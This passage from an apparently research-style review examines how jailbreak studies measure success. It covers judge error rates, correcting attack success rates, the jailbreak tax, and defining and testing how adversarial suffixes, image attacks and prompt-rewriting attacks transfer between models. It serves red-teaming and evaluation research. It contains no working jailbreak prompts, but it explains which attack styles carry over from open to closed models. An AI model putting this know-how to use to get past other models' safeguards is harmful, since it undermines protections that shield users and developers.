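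FAR.AI's stricter rule suits requests about weapons or hacking, where the danger lies mainly in the practical details. It would work badly for hate speech, which can do harm without instructions or accurate facts. Jiang, Li and colleagues argue in *SceneJailEval* that the criteria should therefore depend on the type of harm. Their system sorts each exchange into one of 14 scenarios and applies only the criteria chosen for that scenario. For example, it checks medical or legal advice for missing risk warnings, and sexual material for explicitness. It then scores the severity of a successful jailbreak separately, so that a mild violation doesn't count the same as a dangerous one.

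MLCommons makes a similar allowance within a single scale. For hate, defamation, copyright, privacy and sexual content, a complete and reusable text can receive the top enablement score without containing any instructions. Adapting the criteria makes averages across types of harm harder to interpret, because what counts as a success differs between categories.

### How often the judges are wrong

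Studies have to apply their success criteria to thousands of responses, and most now use language models as judges. A judge can miss a real success or wrongly flag a safe response. MLCommons and FAR.AI both estimated these error rates by comparing their judges' decisions with people's.

| | MLCommons | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge missed | 16.4% | 23.6% |
| Safe responses that the judge wrongly flagged | 37.9% | 2.3% |
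| Labelled responses | 859 | 600 |

MLCommons tuned its judge to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which tends to produce more false alarms. FAR.AI requires a response to pass three tests, which tends to produce fewer false alarms but miss more unsafe responses. Either choice can be reasonable. A developer looking for weaknesses may prefer false alarms to missed failures, while someone accusing a company of poor safeguards needs to be sure that the reported successes are real.

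The human labels also have weaknesses. Nine people labelled the same 40 responses for MLCommons and agreed well on the final verdict (reliability 0.88), but less on the two underlying scores, legitimization (0.54) and enablement (0.63). One person then labelled all the remaining responses, so a systematic mistake by that person would count as the judge's error.

At FAR.AI, two annotators labelled a fifth of the sample, with an agreement of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. None of the annotators was an expert in the subject matter. The team then re-examined the 84 responses on which the judge and the first label disagreed, without showing reviewers either verdict. This reversed 18 labels and lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. The team did not re-examine responses on which the judge and the annotator had agreed, so every reversal brought a label into agreement with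 the judge. The final error rates may therefore be somewhat too low.

The averages also hide differences between subjects. FAR.AI's judge missed 33.3% of real successes in biology but only 11.4% in cyber. The sample contained no real successes against Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so it can't show how often the judge would miss a success against such well-defended models.

Some studies report judge quality only as a single score. Jiang and colleagues, for example, report an F1 score of 0.917 for their system on their own data. F1 combines the share of real successes that a judge finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. It is useful for ranking judges on the same responses, but it doesn't provide the two separate error rates needed to correct an attack success rate.

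### Correcting a success rate for judge error

Chouldechova and colleagues give the equation that links the observed rate to the true one. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge catches and f is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, the expected observed rate is

q = tα + f(1 − α).

The first term counts the successes the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

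α = (q − f) / (t − f).

Neither MLCommons nor FAR.AI has published rates corrected in this way, so the following results are new arithmetic from their published errors. FAR.AI's judge misses 23.6% of successes, which makes t = 0.764, and f = 0.023. For an observed success rate of 10%,

α = (0.10 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 0.104.

An observed rate of 10% would imply a true rate of about 10.4%, because at this level the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. At other levels they don't, so an observed 3% would imply a true rate of about 0.9%, and an observed 50% would imply about 64%. The error rates are also uncertain. Using the ends of FAR.AI's 95% confidence intervals, an observed 10% could correspond to a true rate from about 7% to 13%.

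For the MLCommons benchmark, t = 0.836 and f = 0.379. Applied to the 18.65% of responses that the judge marked unsafe under attack, the correction gives

α = (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) ≈ −0.42.

The formula gives a success rate of minus 42%, which is impossible. A judge that wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses would mark about 38% of responses as unsafe even if all of them were safe. This judge marked only half that many, so the error rates measured on the calibration set cannot hold across the whole benchmark.

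The calibration set differs from the benchmark in ways that could explain this. Its 859 responses come from 15 base requests and a different group of twelve models, and it omits two of the benchmark's attacks. It may also contain more responses that are hard to judge. If the judge flags unsafe responses more often than safe ones, its false-alarm rate can't exceed the share of all responses it flags. The rate would then be at most 18.65% for transformed requests and 11.08% for plain ones, but the true rates are unknown.

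FAR.AI's correction also depends on its sample. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the team chose about equal numbers of responses that the judge had accepted and rejected. Among the 206 rejected responses, people found 58 real successes, or 28%. If the same proportion held in a test where the judge accepted 10% of responses, the true success rate would be around 35%, far above the 10.4% that the formula gives. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, people found no real successes among 198 rejected responses. A reliable correction needs human labels for a random sample of responses from the test being corrected.

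Judge error can also distort comparisons, even when the judge is equally accurate on each model. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of successes and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses, which gives an observed success rate of 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. They therefore recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack. They cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error that was rare with other models.

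The same problem can affect a resilience gap. If the judge has the same error rates on plain and transformed requests, the false alarms cancel in the subtraction, and the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by t − f. That factor is less than one, so the attacks look less effective than they are. But Maple and colleagues found that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge than responses to ordinary prompts, so equal error rates are unlikely. Extra false alarms on transformed requests would widen the gap, and disguised answers that the judge can't decode would narrow it.

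MLCommons also grades each model by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model. Maple and colleagues expect this to offset part of the error that all models share. But division doesn't remove false alarms as subtraction does. Suppose the reference model's true unsafe rate is 5% and another model's is 20%, four times as high. A judge that catches 85% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would produce rates of 13.75% and 25%, a ratio of only 1.8. MLCommons would then grade the second model "Fair", although its true ratio corresponds to "Poor".

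### Whether the answers are any good

A judge may confirm that an answer is detailed and relevant without knowing whether it is correct. Timm and colleagues, for instance, require enough detail for an expert to check an answer, but they don't check its accuracy. This matters because a transformation can make a model less competent as well as less cautious. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this loss of competence and introduced a way to measure it without evaluating dangerous answers.

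They took questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and made models refuse them. For some tests they instructed or trained a model to decline the whole subject. For others they reworded mathematics problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safety training would make it refuse. They also wrote versions about unicorns and potions, to check that strange wording alone didn't cause the mistakes. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that is lost:

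JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil.

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it was trained to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions it answered when jailbroken. If BaseUtil is 80% and JailUtil is 60%, the jailbreak tax is 25%, because the 20-point drop is a quarter of BaseUtil.

Nikolić and colleagues measured the "jailbreak tax", the accuracy a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak. Across eight attacks, the tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The largest losses came from attacks that use another language model to rewrite the prompt, even though the researchers had told that model not to change the question. Telling the target model to ignore the instruction to refuse did not reduce its accuracy, so that instruction had not destroyed its ability to answer. The researchers found no clear relation between an attack's success rate and its tax.

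An attack with a high success rate can therefore be less useful than one with a lower rate. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly. An attack that gets an answer 90% of the time but has a 50% tax yields correct answers to 36% of questions. An attack that gets an answer only 50% of the time but has no tax yields correct answers to 40%.

Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, and found that the tax was no smaller in the larger models. If that held generally, developers could count on jailbreaks to degrade some of the help an attacker gets. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a different result with newer models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested them on harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy,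 while Claude Opus 4.6, set to its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%.

The two studies tested different kinds of jailbreak as well as models of different ages. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used by Zhu and colleagues disguise the text with a cipher, and weaker models often failed because they could not decode the question. In an audit of three models, decoding success correlated strongly with correct answers (0.79). Better models would naturally lose less accuracy under such attacks. None of the 28 jailbreaks needed a language model to write it, so the study didn't test attacks in which a model rewrites the request, which had caused the largest losses in the earlier study. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, to imitate an attacker searching for the most effective wording. The jailbreak tax has clearly shrunk for fixed templates and ciphers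 on Claude models, but it may still be large for attacks that rewrite the request.

In the newer study, jailbreaks still reduced performance more on questions that demand more reasoning. Across the five models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary test of a longer, step-by-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40%. Timm and colleagues therefore overstate the study's findings when they cite it as evidence that the tax "disappears" as models become more capable. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not assume jailbroken answers will be poor unless they have tested the particular model, attack and task.

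## Designing a test of transfer

A jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another. How often it fails matters to attackers who can't practise on their intended target, and to developers who want to know whether their own model shares a weakness found in someone else's. Papers define the rate of transfer from a source model to a target in several ways, so the same results can give a rate of 12%, 18% or 30%.

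### Three claims that papers call transfer

Some studies test whether the same prompt works on more than one model. *JailBound* (2026) built attacks on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters and sent the finished prompts to other models without adjusting them. An attacker who relies on this kind of transfer needs no contact with the target until the prompts are ready.

Other studies test whether the same technique works when someone applies it afresh to each model. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attack methods on ten models. Methods that revise a prompt after each refusal did so separately on each model, so the final prompts could differ. To measure how evenly a method's success is spread over N models, they use a concentration index,

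CIPA = Σ [αᵢ / (α₁ + … + α_N)]²,

where αᵢ is the method's success rate on model i. With ten models, the index is 0.1 if the method succeeds equally often on all of them and 1 if it succeeds on only one. Xu and colleagues list it among their measures of transferability, although no prompt has to work on more than one model. The index also ignores how often the method succeeds. A method that succeeds on 2% of requests to every model scores the same 0.1 as one that succeeds on 80%.

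Transfer can also mean that an attack policy, a program that has learned from earlier results which attack to try next, works on models it wasn't trained on. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) trained policies for 10,000 trials against one open model, then ran them without retraining for 5,000 trials against another. It reports "retention", the success rate on the new model divided by the rate for a policy trained and tested on the same model. One policy trained on Llama 3 had a success rate of 31.2% on Mistral, compared with a same-model rate of 36.3%, so its retention was 86%.

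Blocking known prompts can stop stored text from working, but it may not stop someone who applies the technique again or a policy that generates new prompts. A study that finds only that a technique works on many models hasn't shown that an attacker could prepare prompts on one model and use them on another.

### Transfer and universality

An attack is universal if it works across many requests on a given model, and it transfers if it works on a model other than its source. The notation of Chouldechova and colleagues allows the source model L₀ to differ from the target L, and the practice requests D₀ to differ from the test requests D.

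| | Same model (L = L₀) | Different model (L ≠ L₀) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice requests (D = D₀) | Direct attack on the requests it was fitted to | Transfer between models |
| New requests (D ≠ D₀) | Generalisation to new requests | Both at once |

An attack that rewrites every request differently can transfer between models without being universal, since each prompt serves only one request. FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks had to work across a whole domain of requests, but only on one model.

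If a study changes the model and the requests together, readers can't tell which change lowered the success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of its practice requests on the source model and on 30% of new requests on the target model. Testing the other two combinations would help explain the loss. If the attack succeeds on 70% of new requests on the source and 35% of practice requests on the target, most of the loss comes from changing the model.

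*GPT-Red* (2026) reports two kinds of test for a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The researchers replayed stored attacks against GPT versions kept out of the attacking model's training, which tests whether the text transfers. They also compared the attacking model with other methods on tasks it had not trained on. Success on those tasks shows that the attacking model can handle new tasks, not that a stored attack works on a new model.

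### Choosing source and target models

The choice of models depends on who would use the result. An attacker typically develops prompts on an open model and then uses them on a closed one. Cai and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction that matters for defence, from three large models to six small ones with 125 million to about one billion parameters. They wanted to run each prompt on a small model first, so that a filter could stop the prompt from reaching the large model if the small model's drafts were unsafe. Their results help evaluate that defence, but they can't show how often prompts made on small models would work on large ones.

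Researchers also need to decide which models count as related. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) groups models by developer, so it puts Google's open Gemma models with its closed Gemini models, and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models with its closed GPT models. This grouping is easy to apply, but outsiders can't check how much training the open and closed models share. Models in a "family" may share a developer, training data or descent from the same trained model, and these relationships may affect transfer differently.

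Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the effect of sharing training data from the effect of sharing a base model. They started with base models of one billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different collections of data. For each collection, there were three base models pretrained with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of its data. The team then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, which differed only in the order of the safety-training examples, for 150 models in all.

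In one test of transfer, researchers sent each model thousands of jailbreak prompts and collected 20 responses to each prompt. They called a prompt reliable on a model if no more than 10% of the usable responses were refusals, then counted how often a prompt that was reliable on one model was also reliable on another.

| What the two models share | Reliable prompts that were also reliable on the other model |
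|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 75.0% |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 60.9% |
| Neither | 58.7% |

Deriving two models from the same trained model made a much larger difference than training them on the same data. However, these are small models from one research programme, with a shared design and shared safety training. Even the pairs in the last row are probably more alike than models from two companies, so 58.7% is not an estimate of transfer between commercial developers' models. The automated judge also missed many refusals, and a human audit lowered the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%.

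A study should therefore report whether the models in each pair descend from the same base model, come from the same developer or have no known connection. Models from different developers aren't necessarily independent. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that training one model on another's harmless answers can make attacks transfer better between them.

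Testing transfer between related models as well as unrelated ones lets readers compare the results. Testing only related models may overstate how widely an attack works, but leaving them out may understate the danger to a closed model whose developer has also released an open one.

### Measuring strength, success and transfer

Angell and colleagues tested transfer with a fixed set of 10,329 prompts, made by combining each of 33 jailbreak strategies with each of 313 harmful requests. They collected ten answers to every prompt from each of 20 open models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful).

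For a base request p and its transformed version p̃, let r₁ to r₁₀ be a model's answers. The strength of the attack on that model is the mean score,

μ(p̃, model) = (1/10) × Σ J(p, rⱼ),

and its success is the highest score,

δ(p̃, model) = max J(p, rⱼ).

To calculate transfer, Angell and colleagues keep the attacks whose strength on the source is at least a threshold τ, and average their success on the target:

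Transfer(τ) = mean of δ(p̃, target) over all attacks with μ(p̃, source) ≥ τ.

An attack therefore enters the calculation only if it works consistently on the source, but it needs to work only once in ten tries on the target to count in full. For example, a hypothetical attack that scores 0.6 on every source answer has a strength and a success of 0.6. Another that scores 0.9 on one source answer and 0 on the other nine has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first attack enters the calculation.

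Suppose the steady attack then scores 0.8 once and 0 nine times on the target. Its success there is 0.8, the maximum, although its average score is only 0.08. The maximum is a suitable measure when an attacker can ask repeatedly and recognise the best answer, but it also gives the judge ten chances to mislabel a harmless answer as harmful. To test whether the attack works as dependably on the target as on the source, a study should compare its strength on both.

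The result is also an average score rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. A transfer value of 0.5 could mean that half the attacks succeeded completely and half failed, or that every attack got a moderately harmful answer. Publishing the distribution of scores, or the share above a stated cut-off, would distinguish these cases.

Sampling ten responses reduces the effect of chance. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten scores ran from the bottom of the scale to the top, so a single response could have made the same attack look useless or completely successful. Cai and colleagues took one response from the large model and up to 35 from the small one, and averaged the small model's results. Averaging more responses makes the estimate steadier but doesn't automatically raise it, whereas extra responses do raise it when one success is enough for the attack to count as successful.

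The strength threshold affects which attacks the study describes. Angell and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 0.9 in their experiments on changing the source model. A high threshold limits the study to the attacks that an attacker would be most likely to keep after practising, but having fewer attacks makes the estimate less certain. The threshold also selects a different set of attacks for each source. A resistant source may contribute only a few powerful strategies, while a weak one contributes hundreds of ordinary ones, so a difference in transfer between two sources may come from which attacks passed the threshold on each.

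To compare all 20 models, Angell and colleagues used another measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). They counted an attack as successful on the target if its highest score was at least 0.5. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success on the target had greater strength on the source than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. At 0.5, source strength predicts success no better than chance, and at 1 it separates successes from failures perfectly. Because the AUROC measures how well results on one model predict results on another, it can be high even if very few attacks succeed on the target. They also averaged the two directions for each pair, which hides cases where attacks transfer better one way than the other.

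### Lucky results on the source

Selecting attacks by their success on the source also causes a problem when responses vary by chance. Suppose each of 200 attacks has a 40% chance of success on each try. About 80 succeed on the source the first time. If the researchers send those 80 to the same model again, only about 32 succeed, so this method would give a transfer rate of 40% from the model to itself.

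When researchers keep only the attacks that succeeded on the source model and measure its success from the same responses, the source automatically scores 100%. A target that scores 40% on those attacks may be just as vulnerable as the source.

Chang and colleagues avoided this error by splitting the source's responses in half. They used one half to find the tenth of prompts that worked best, and the other to measure how often those prompts worked on the source. They divided the partner model's success rate on these prompts by the source's rate from the second half. The ratio was 0.994 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.931 for different runs on the same data, and 0.919 for different data. A study that has collected only one response per attack can get a similar reference point by sending the selected attacks to the source again.

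### One set of results, several transfer rates

Even with a simple yes-or-no judge, the transfer rate depends on its denominator. Suppose researchers send 200 attacks to a source and a target, once each, with these results:

| | Succeeds on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on source | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Fails on source | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 36 | 164 | 200 |

| What the study counts | Calculation | Rate |
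|---|---|---|
| Target successes among attacks that succeeded on the source | 24 of 80 | 30% |
| Attacks that succeeded on both models | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| Target successes among all attacks | 36 of 200 | 18% |
| Target successes among attacks that failed on the source | 12 of 120 | 10% |

The 30% is the success rate on the target for an attacker who practises on the source and sends only the prompts that worked there. Angell and colleagues measure transfer this way, although they use scores and a strength threshold. The 18% is the success rate if the attacker sends every prompt, which matches Xu and colleagues' definition of cross-model transferability. The 12% is the share of all attacks that broke both models. Cai and colleagues describe their rate as the proportion of successful jailbreaks that transfer, which suggests the 30%, but their formula divides by all the attacks and would give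 12%.

Using a different source can change two of these figures even though the target is no more or less safe. Suppose only 20 of the same 200 attacks succeed on a more resistant source, and ten of those are among the 36 that succeed on the target. The rate among source successes rises from 30% to 50%, the joint rate falls from 12% to 5%, and the target's overall rate stays at 18%.

The 30% also needs to be compared with the success rate on the target of attacks that failed on the source. That rate was 10%, which is 20 percentage points lower. If the 200 attacks were independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference would be about 11 points either way, so there is some evidence that the source helps to identify attacks that will work on the target. If both groups had succeeded on the target 30% of the time, practising on the source would not have helped the attacker choose which prompts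 to send.

The target's answers to the plain requests would show whether some of the difference comes from milder requests. Suppose the target answers 20% of the plain requests behind the 80 source successes and 5% of those behind the other 120. The transformations then add ten points in the first group and five in the second. Milder requests would account for 15 of the 20 points, rather than any similarity in how the two models respond to the transformations.

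Xu and colleagues also report a transfer ratio, which divides the target's success rate by the source's. Here it is 18% divided by 40%, or 0.45. The ratio exceeds 1 when the attacks succeed more often on the target, which they think happens when the source has stronger safeguards. The ratio is a poor measure of danger, because an attack that rarely works on the source can have a very high ratio even if its success rate on the target is modest. In their results, the attack with the highest average ratio, 2.62, succeeded on the targets only 11.42% of the time. The attack with the highest average success rate on the targets, 43.42%, had a ratio of 0.46.

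Readers can calculate all of these rates if a study publishes the four counts from the first table. They can't calculate the others from a single figure such as "30% transfer".

### When the target helped to make the attacks

A transfer test is meaningful only if neither the target nor a closely related model helped make or select the attacks. Otherwise, success on the target is partly direct success. The target can influence the attacks by writing prompts, supplying the feedback that guides a search, or being one of the models on which researchers choose their settings. If researchers train an attack policy on several models, each of them is a source model.

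Maple and colleagues meant to keep the models that write attack prompts separate from the target models in the MLCommons benchmark, but the small Qwen2.5 model that wrote prompts for one attack was also a target, in compressed form and under a slightly different name on the hosting service. For the next version, the team plans to check for overlaps beforehand by comparing the underlying models instead of the names services give them.

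Maple and colleagues estimated how much the overlap could have mattered. Let R be the target's unsafe rate over the benchmark's eleven attacks, and x its unsafe rate for the affected attack. If each attack supplies an eleventh of the responses, the rate without that attack is (11R − x)/10, so removing it lowers the rate by

R − (11R − x)/10 = (x − R)/10.

Since x can't exceed 1, the reduction is at most (1 − R)/10. If R is 30%, the limit is 0.07, or seven percentage points. Maple and colleagues give the formula's unit as "percentage points", which would make the limit 0.07 percentage points, a hundred times too small. They conclude that removing the attack would not change the model's grade.

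This limit covers only the attack that used the model to write prompts. The model was also one of the three development models that the team used to choose the settings for all eleven attacks. Including it could have raised its unsafe rate on every attack, so the true effect could be larger than the limit. Measuring the true effect would require choosing the settings again without this model and repeating the test.

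The other two development models were Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1, and the targets included newer models from the same families, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rule allowed this because the models are different, but a strict test of transfer to unrelated models would leave out both targets or report them separately. Both had negative resilience gaps, so the attacks were not effective on them, though they might have been even less effective without the family relationship.

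Contamination can also make a target look more resistant than it is. If its developer trained it to refuse the test prompts, its refusals are weak evidence of how it would respond to new prompts of the same kind. Chang and colleagues knew what their models had trained on, so they could remove test prompts that shared runs of eight words or word pieces with the safety data. Researchers testing a commercial model usually can't do this, but they can use unpublished prompts, since a public collection may already be in the training data.

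### A table of sources and targets

An average transfer rate over many pairs of models may not match the rate for any single pair. In the invented results below, models A1 and A2 come from the same developer and B comes from another. The researchers developed 100 attacks against each model and tried all 300 on every model. The last row shows how each target responded to 100 plain requests.

| Attacks made on | Success on A1 | Success on A2 | Success on B |
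|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 60% ± 10 (direct) | 45% ± 10 | 10% ± 6 |
| A2 | 40% ± 10 | 55% ± 10 (direct) | 12% ± 6 |
| B | 15% ± 7 | 35% ± 9 | 50% ± 10 (direct) |
| No attack | 3% ± 3 | 15% ± 7 | 2% ± 3 |

The six transfer results average 26%, but none of them is within eight points of that figure. Each column compares sources on the same target. On A1, attacks made on its relative, A2, have a success rate 25 points higher than attacks made on B, which is more than chance would easily explain. On A2, attacks made on A1 have only a ten-point advantage over those made on B, too small to be sure of with 100 attacks per source. A2 also answers more plain requests, so its high rates partly reflect general weakness. Attacks transfer more easily from B to A2 than from A2 to B.

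Results from a single source model can't show whether an attack transfers because the target resembles the source or because the target is easy to attack. In *Not All Turns Matter*, for example, a policy trained on a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters succeeded on 76.51% of requests to that model and 80.50% to a smaller Gemma 3 model. The smaller model may share the larger one's weaknesses, or it may be easier to attack by any method. Testing attacks from unrelated source models on the same two targets would help to distinguish these explanations.

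*JailBound* uses one source model for all its transfer results, so it can compare targets but can't show whether another source would rank them the same way. Xu and colleagues used four sources and three targets. They averaged each attack's results over all twelve pairs, two of which match models from the same developer, so the average mixes transfer within and between model families.

Using several source models also guards against mistaking a peculiarity of one model for a general result. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates and found that the same template was best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. A researcher who tested only one model would therefore usually have recommended a different template if the model had come from another run on the same data.

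The margins of error in a table depend on which results the researchers treat as independent. If 200 attacks combine ten techniques with 20 requests, they are not 200 independent pieces of evidence, since one unusually good technique affects 20 results. The bootstrap, a common way to calculate uncertainty, draws many random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result for each. Drawing whole techniques or whole requests preserves the links between results that share them.

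A confidence interval computed by resampling prompts shows how much the result might change with other prompts, but not with other models. The 20 models in Angell and colleagues' study form 380 ordered pairs, and each model appears in 38 of them, so one unusual model can influence a tenth of the pairs. To estimate how the result might change with models outside the test, researchers have to resample the models too. With only three or four models, the resulting interval will usually be wide.

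## What transfer experiments have found

In published transfer experiments, success rates on the target model have ranged from zero to more than 80%. In early work, two teams used the same method on different targets. One found strings of text that worked on most of the models it tried, while the other found that its strings usually failed on other models. Later studies have looked for properties of models and attacks that explain when transfer happens.

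### Strings made on open models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues built their strings on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, using 25 harmful requests. They then added the strings to 388 new requests and sent the combined prompts to five commercial models.

| Target | Plain requests | One string made on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
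| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The highest rates are in the last column, where each request gets up to four tries. The PaLM 2 rates are also generous, because the team collected eight answers to each prompt from that model and counted a success if any of them succeeded.

This test changed both the model and the requests, but the new requests account for little of the drop. A string made using one Vicuna model succeeded 98% of the time on new requests to the same model.

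Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. The results for strings made on Vicuna alone partly fit this explanation, with success rates of about 34% on both GPT models and only 2.6% on Claude 1. But the same strings also had a 31.7% success rate on Google's PaLM 2, though with eight answers per prompt.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) used the same search method to make three strings for each source model or group of source models, then tried them on 13 open models. They tested the strings on the same 25 requests they had used to make them, so unfamiliar requests could not explain a failure on another model. They reported the rise in success rate over plain requests in percentage points, counting any fall as zero.

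The first tests used the same groups of source models as Zou and colleagues. The strings worked on some other models, but the average rise in harmful answers was zero on three, one each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families. Developers had trained these three by preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Models that had learned safety only from example answers were much easier to attack. Plain requests, without the strings, did not reveal this difference, since three of the five example-trained models examined gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of them.

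Strings made on the preference-trained models transferred no better. This is weak evidence about transfer, because many of these strings barely worked on the models they were made on. The three strings made on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model raised the success rate on that model by an average of only four points.

The two papers are compatible. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. They gave both results little weight, because OpenAI might have blocked such strings in the meantime and outsiders don't know which filters and system prompts a commercial model uses. They claimed only that this method rarely finds strings that transfer to preference-trained models, not that such strings cannot exist.

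### Images that worked only on their source

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open vision-language models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used gradients to adjust an image until a model complied with the harmful requests that accompanied it, then tested the same image on other models.

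The image always worked on the model it was made for, and across many different requests, so it was universal in the sense used here. It did not transfer to any unrelated model, and sharing the image-processing component or the language model made no difference. The team also made images that each targeted eight models at once, and these worked on all eight but on no other model.

They then tried near copies, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were.

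| Relationship of the target to the source | Result on the target |
|---|---|
| Same starting parameters, with extra training data | Score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source |
| The same model after three times as much training | About 40%, compared with about 30% without the attack |
| Same starting parameters, but training in two stages instead of one | No transfer |

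Schaeffer and colleagues found that a jailbreak image made against eight near copies of a target model transferred well to the target, unless the target was the one trained in two stages. They had no exact definition of "highly similar", so they could describe which pairs of models shared a weakness but could not have predicted whether a new pair would.

A follow-up, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), offers a reason for the contrast with text. It distinguishes attacks on the input that all models share from attacks on a model's own internal representations. Every language model receives the same words, but each vision-language model converts an image into numbers in its own way before the language model uses it, so an attack fitted to one model's conversion may not work on another.

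Gupta and colleagues tested this by building internal attacks on image classifiers and language models, where attacks through the shared input were already known to transfer. The internal attacks worked on the model they were built on but did not transfer to others. They also built attacks through the shared input that transferred between vision-language models. The 2024 failures are therefore weak evidence that vision-language models are safe from transfer in general.

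### Similarity between models

Angell and colleagues measured the similarity between each pair of 20 open models, which ranged from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared that similarity with how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on the other.

To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded how it represented each one internally, four fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly, its nearest neighbours. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their neighbours:

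similarity = (neighbour links found in both models) / (neighbour links found in at least one).

If two models share 50 of the 100 neighbours for every instruction, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Few pairs exceeded 0.5, which corresponds to about 67 shared neighbours. The measure doesn't depend on the scale or orientation of each model's internal numbers, so it works for models of different sizes. Because the instructions are harmless, two models can't score as similar merely by refusing the same things.

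In this sample, all highly similar model pairs showed strong transfer, while transfer between less similar pairs ranged from weak to strong. "Strong" here means a high AUROC, averaged over both directions, so results on one model predicted results on the other even if few attacks succeeded on either.

The finding is less certain than 380 ordered pairs might suggest. Both measures are the same in either direction, so the 20 models give only 190 separate pairs. In 57 of these, the models come from the same family and may share training data and safety training as well as representations. Angell and colleagues also measured similarity at the layer that predicted transfer best, which tends to make a relationship look stronger than it would in new data. They report a tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six models are that large, giving 15 pairs.

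In a separate experiment on three pairs of models from different families, making the source and target more similar increased transfer. This is better evidence of a causal link than the comparison of existing models, because the models in each pair had no common developer that could explain the change. However, the increases in transfer did not closely match the increases in similarity. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. The experiment may also have changed something else that affects transfer.

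### What a transferable string does inside a model

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for the changes inside a model that accompany a suffix's success. They used four open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model.

Earlier research had found that a model's internal state differs in a consistent way between harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference is called the refusal direction, v. If a(p) is the model's state at the end of request p, and a(p + s) its state when string s follows the request, the string's push away from refusal is

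push = a(p)·v − a(p + s)·v.

Most of the analysis concerns strings that worked on new requests to the same model, which is closer to universality than to transfer between models. A larger push was associated with a higher chance of success on all four models. With the other measured properties at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 to 37, depending on the model. How similar the old and new requests were in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

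The test of transfer between models used only one pair. Strings made on a Llama 3.2 model, which was hard to jailbreak, worked better on an easier Qwen2.5 model than strings made on Qwen worked on Llama. The push again predicted transfer success from Llama to Qwen. There were too few successes in the other direction to find any pattern.

The push is measured just before the model starts to answer, so it may be little more than an early sign that the model will comply. Ball and colleagues have identified what a successful string does, but not why the same string has that effect in two separately trained models.

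### Techniques that carry over

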